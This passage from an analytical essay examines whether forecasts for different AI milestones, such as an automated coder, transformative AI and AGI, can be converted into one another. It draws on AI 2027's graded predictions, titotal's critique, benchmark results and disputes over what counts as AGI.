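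The choice of gap greatly affects probabilities for particular years. Lifland gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030, so a three-year gap implies a 50% chance of TED-AI by January 2033. With a six-year gap, the chance of TED-AI by that date is below 10%, which is Lifland's chance of AC by January 2027. With a one-year gap, it is above 50%.

For a more confident forecaster, the gap can matter more than everything else. Kokotajlo's August forecast for AC has only three and a quarter years between its 10% and 90% dates. Adding one year gives a range for TED-AI from January 2028 to April 2031, while adding six gives January 2033 to April 2036, so the two ranges don't even overlap. (Six years is probably too long for his forecast. The model produced that distance with a median AC date in 2030, and in the model an early AC tends to bring a shorter gap.)

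Five years probably also understates the total error. Six of the eight gaps come from members of the AI Futures Project or from their model, so they share many assumptions. Each gap is uncertain too. Davidson's median was three years, but his 80% range ran from 0.3 to 20 years. Even if AC arrived exactly on Lifland's median date, the 80% range for TED-AI would run from April 2030 to January 2050.

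### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dated predictions about many quantities that can be compared with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated a pace for each quantity, where 100% means it changed as fast as predicted. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A preliminary update in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and an August estimate gave a range of 70–90%.

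In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, this would take about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the graded predictions all concern the period before full coding automation, so we can't use them to judge whether slow progress before that point means a slow takeoff after it. Before allowing for help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to slow progress further.

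The grades for individual quantities are more informative about conversion. If the scenario had linked the quantities correctly, they would all have progressed at a similar pace relative to its predictions. In February, AI companies' revenue was at about 80% of its predicted level, while the speed-up of AI software research was at only about 17%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. Anyone who used *AI 2027* to infer the research speed-up from revenue would have greatly overestimated it. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, which it says explains part of the low figure.

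By November 2026, AI's speed-up of progress no longer seemed to be behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that it had reached the level the scenario predicted for April 2027, five months later. If the other quantities had continued at July's 75% pace, they would have reached only the levels predicted for about June 2026, so the two measures would place November 2026 at points ten months apart in the same scenario.

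### Titotal's criticism

In 2025 the blogger titotal examined the two models behind the SC date in *AI 2027*. One extended METR's time horizon trend. The other was the chain of gaps described earlier, which started from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Titotal argued that the models had very little empirical support and that their faster-than-exponential growth curve was arbitrary. Titotal also showed that the RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the time horizon trend.

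Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted the point about RE-Bench and agreed that it perhaps didn't belong in the model. They dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, admitted that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of the model, and offered titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They kept their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. The updated models had medians of 2029 and 2030, two years later than the originals, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

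Lifland's AGI median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. It says in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of the criticisms also helped it build the replacement model.

All these changes made the forecasts later, but the group's latest forecast is earlier again. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the original SC medians of 2027 and 2028 will have been closer than the corrected ones. That would not make titotal's objections wrong, because a badly supported model can be right by luck. The objections also don't bear directly on the gap between SC and AGI, because titotal examined only the SC forecast.

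### Forecasts that have resolved

No one has scored a forecast of the gap between two major AI milestones. The closest substitutes are simultaneous forecasts of smaller events, and very few exist.

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI benchmark scores and AI's effects for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, but those for revenue and public concern were not:

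| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
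| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters who knew roughly how capable AI would be still expected only half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, would have given only $19.2 billion. If revenue grew at a constant rate during 2025, it passed the median forecast of $16 billion in early August, so that forecast was about five months late on a one-year horizon. That timing error is modest, but revenue was already growing steadily, and people forecasting explosive growth would have no such trend to extend.

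Greenblatt reports a more direct test in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's collection of tasks. By spring 2026 it seemed to be about 20 times as long, and Greenblatt considered a factor well above 100 plausible. The difference between 4 and 20 is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. If the true factor was 100, the error was about 19 months. Both measurements covered the same kind of ability on the same scale, so converting between them should have been much easier than converting from coding to all cognitive work.

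Greenblatt's mistake was in the same direction as most recent errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took between six and 18. These are errors in the dates of single events, which don't necessarily cause errors in conversion. A forecaster who puts every milestone exactly one year too late still converts between them correctly, because the gaps are right.

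## Whether the forecasts can be compared at all

Calling a gap wrong assumes that a correct gap exists and that each forecaster had a definite event in mind. There are at least five reasons to doubt these assumptions.

How much damage they do depends on what a conversion is meant to produce. An exact conversion of Lifland's January 2030 median for the automated coder (AC) would give the date Lifland would name for TED-AI. A conversion with a stated error would give a range, such as April 2030 to January 2050, which follows from Davidson's interval. An ordering would show only that TED-AI is unlikely to come before AC, or that Kokotajlo expects faster progress than Lifland.

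### Capability has no single dimension

Shared scales work best if AI improves at everything together, which it clearly wasn't doing in autumn 2026. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that it had also solved the tier's last unsolved problem. But the model scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives that figure and reports 41.3% for Anthropic's own Fable 5.2.

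According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the index contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took human professionals 11.5 hours. Reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元 adds that the usual pattern, in which tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, holds in programming but not on this index. If so, a working-time threshold that suits AC may mean little for TED-AI.

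Benchmark indexes show smaller differences of the same kind. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), two more than Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Astra trails it by 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although it came first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields. They chose fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a different choice of fields could have produced a different winner.

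A high overall score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The AI Futures Project also has doubts about its own scale, and in August 2026 it called the idea that a single number, training compute, determines capability "increasingly fraught".

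The reply is that conversion needs a joint distribution of the two dates, not a common scale, and anyone with beliefs about both milestones can give that distribution. Uneven capability then appears as a gap between the dates. Astra's score in mathematics is six ECI points above its score in software engineering, which is about five months of progress if both scores rise by 15 points a year.

The gap between mathematics and freelance work is longer. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects acceptably, or odds of about 1 to 39. A year later, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, or odds of 0.7 to 1, which are 27 times higher. If the odds keep growing at that rate, a model will reach 97.6% in early 2028, about a year and a half after Astra did so on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because some of the improvement came from a better set-up, in which a second AI inspects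 the work and sends it back for changes, and because reviewers might not accept 97.6% of anyone's work.

Past unevenness is also an imperfect guide to future unevenness. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes a pattern that lasted through most generations of Anthropic's models, so a forecaster could have allowed for it. But the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within one point by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A forecaster can always state a joint distribution, but without a dependable scale there is less evidence to base it on.

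### Forecasters may have no fixed belief to convert

Converting a forecast assumes that the forecaster has a belief about the first milestone. In the surveys of AI researchers, the median dates for the all-tasks and all-occupations milestones were 69 years apart, although their definitions are logically close. Respondents may therefore have made up a date on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. If so, converting their answers to another milestone would be pointless, because a different wording could have produced very different answers.

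Averaging over several wordings helps if there is a belief underneath:

stated date = believed date + error from the wording

If the errors are independent, centred on zero and similar in size, averaging four wordings halves the typical error. But if there is no underlying belief, the average depends on which wordings the researchers chose. For example, if one wording yields 2047 and another yields 2116, the average is about 2081. Adding a third wording that also yields 2047 lowers the average to 2070, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

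Asking for both dates together is a better test. Respondents who see the two questions side by side may notice that "every occupation" can hardly come decades after "every task", and then revise one answer or explain the difference. Researchers could ask half the respondents about tasks first and the other half about occupations first. If both groups give a similar gap, they probably have a real view about it, even if their dates remain unstable. If the gap still depends on the order of the questions, it can't be used to convert forecasts reliably.

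Professional AI forecasters should do better, since they choose their own definitions and revisit them every few months. But the gap between Lifland's forecasts for coding and AGI nearly tripled in nine months. That could be a reasonable response to a new model, but it means a gap taken from an old forecast may no longer reflect the forecaster's view.

### Definitions are read loosely

In Samotsvety (2023), an AI passes the adversarial Turing test if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of its human rivals. But the team told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" and not "as is".

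There was a good reason to follow the spirit of the definition. Judges might still recognise an AI by some harmless quirk long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. An AI could also pass the test and have little economic effect, perhaps because it cost too much to run. Forecasters who follow the spirit of the definition can ignore such cases, but readers no longer know what event each person was forecasting.

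Six of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave median dates for AGI from 2034 to 2039, and the other two gave 2050 and 2060. The two late forecasters may have been more sceptical about AI, or had a more demanding definition of AGI in mind. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. The superforecasters in Hadshar's table gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, while Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by the same year. The forecasts were made less than three months apart, though ChatGPT came out in between. It is easy to check whether Bostrom has affirmed AGI, but each superforecaster had to guess what he would require before doing so.

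Organisers can reduce this uncertainty by describing several borderline systems, such as one that passes the Turing test but can't do an office job, and asking forecasters which would count as AGI. Two people who give different dates but classify every system alike probably disagree about how AI will develop. If they classify the systems differently, at least part of their disagreement is about the meaning of "AGI".

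Another solution is to forecast a proxy that outsiders can check. In late 2025, the crowd's estimate for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. Metaculus also asks how long after the "silver" Turing test is passed AGI will arrive, and the 41 forecasters who answered expected 1.33 years. But adding 1.33 years to May 2029 would require one more bridging assumption, because the two Turing tests are different.

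Proxies also need a fixed procedure. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for its developer's system, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score. A question about the first AI to reach 90% would therefore have had two defensible answers. On the Remote Labor Index, replacing the human reviewers with AI would have inflated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold, 新智元 reports.

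### Some milestones may not be events

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, reject the idea that AGI will arrive at a particular moment and change everything. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which had undoubtedly exploded and whose use had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about observation covers three ways of defining AGI. Some people define it by its effects, as OpenAI did in 2018 with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor regard such effects as facts about the world that depend on what people allow AI to do. For example, an AI can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on patients. Others define AGI by its inner workings, such as real understanding,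 which are hard to observe. Most define it by behaviour on tests, but companies can train AI to do well on tests without making it equally useful elsewhere.

They expect adoption to take decades, whatever a company announces. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on the access and authority people give it. In their view, no level of capability marks the point at which humans lose control.

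When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026, it said the model probably marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the same model as the automated AI research intern he had been hoping for, according to Latent Space. An intern falls well short of a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. Other forecasters didn't treat the matter as settled, and in November Lifland and colleagues still wrote about TED-AI as something in the future.

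This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people won't agree when AGI has arrived. The claim about consequences is harder to test with a system whose status is disputed. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat writes that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring AGI, until the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032.

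In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues answer that a milestone doesn't have to be a sudden break. They say that growth in their own model is continuous but becomes very fast. They also think that how quickly the average firm adopts AI matters less than how quickly AI companies, governments and armed forces do. AI companies in particular can use a new model for research as soon as they have it.

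A gradual process can still pass a milestone on a particular date. A city's population passes a million on some day, even if no one notices, but different ways of drawing the city's boundary put that day in different years. Suppose that reasonable definitions of AGI span 30 ECI points. If AI improves by 15 points a year, the last definition is met two years after the first. If progress is twice as fast, the gap is one year, and if it is half as fast, the gap is four years. Whether AGI looks like an event therefore depends partly on how fast AI is improving, which is what the two camps disagree about.

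The two sides have agreed on a definition for at least one purpose. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans. Both sides accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. A footnote adds that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague think the change could begin somewhat earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that a company could build such a system in the laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the real world.

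The joint essay also shows that much of the dispute is about how soon AI will be able to do jobs once it matches experts on the corresponding benchmarks. All five writers agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on nearly all current benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Uneven capability makes a single AGI date less useful for planning, even for people who fear AI more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in February 2026 that AGI might not be the next big breakthrough because AI's intelligence is "jagged", according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He added that AI might already have dangerous capabilities. A government worried about dangerous capabilities would want a date for each one, since some could come long before AGI.

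### The gap is partly a choice

When one milestone arrives, people may act to delay or hasten the next. An automated coder could alarm governments so much that they restrict further training, or persuade them to pay for more of it. The OpenAI leaders' proposal to require safeguards before each step beyond human ability would deliberately lengthen some gaps between milestones. Political events already affect forecasts. Samotsvety noted that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a conflict over Taiwan.

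Suppose two forecasters agree that TED-AI would follow AC in one year at full speed and in six years if governments intervened. One gives intervention a 30% chance and the other 60%. Their median gaps are one year and six years, although they disagree only about how likely intervention is. Their average gaps are much closer, at 2.5 and 4 years. Someone who saw only the medians might conclude that the two had very different views of AI research.

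The usual answer is to make the forecast conditional and give a separate gap for each policy. Officials deciding whether to slow AI down need to compare the gap if they act with the gap if they don't. An unconditional gap is a poor guide for them because it already includes a guess about what they will decide.

The conditions have to be specific, because "assuming a slowdown" covers cases that could differ by years. A two-year pause in training doesn't necessarily add two years to the gap. If factories keep making chips during the pause, companies will have more computing power when it ends, and progress could then be faster than before. If the pause also covers chip production, or researchers move to other fields, the delay could be longer than the pause.

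### Which comparisons each argument rules out

| Argument | Exact conversion | Conversion with stated error | Ordering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability has no single dimension | Ruled out | Possible, with a wide range | Possible if one milestone includes the other or is far more demanding |
| No fixed belief | Ruled out | Ruled out for most single-question surveys | Unreliable if taken from the answers |
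| Loose reading of definitions | Ruled out | Possible if the range allows for different readings | Possible if the gap is longer than the differences in reading |
| Not an event | Ruled out for AGI | Ruled out for AGI if the argument is right | Mostly possible |
| Gap depends on policy | Ruled out without a stated policy | Possible for each policy | Policy can reverse an expected order |

A forecast for one milestone can be converted exactly into a forecast for another only when the two milestones are equivalent. For example, an economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19% a year, so the same forecast applies to both descriptions. No two of the major AI milestones are equivalent in this way.

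Conversion with a stated error is harder to defeat because a forecaster can widen the range. The cost can be high. Suppose loose reading gives each of two forecasts an independent error with a standard deviation of three years. The difference between the forecasts then has an error of about 4.2 years from this source alone. If the gap between the milestones adds another three years of uncertainty, the total is

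√(4.2² + 3²) ≈ 5.2 years

More of that total comes from not knowing what the forecasters meant than from not knowing how AI will develop. A two-year difference between two such forecasts would be barely informative, but a 20-year difference would still be informative.

Widening the range doesn't help when respondents have no belief to report. It also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that there is no date to be uncertain about. However, their argument applies mainly to AGI and similar terms. Some other milestones are easier to check, since statistical agencies would report growth of 30% a year, and an AI company can ask whether it would rather give up its engineers or its AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare milestones themselves. Their claim that economic effects will follow technical advances by decades is an estimate of the gap between the two, with a wide margin of error.

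Orderings are the hardest to overturn, but many of them are only expectations. The AI Futures Project defends comparisons between very different levels of ability by citing a half-serious 2017 paper about whether a machine could ever be larger than a person. Size, like ability, has no single dimension. A long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. TED-AI and today's models may be far enough apart for the same argument to work, but Astra and Fable 5.1 are not, since each is ahead on some tests.

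Policy can also change the expected order of milestones. Alexander thinks AI will probably surpass human geniuses before ordinary AGI has finished spreading through offices. A 20-year pause on research that left existing AI in use could easily reverse that order. An order that follows from the definitions, such as the one between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, would still hold.
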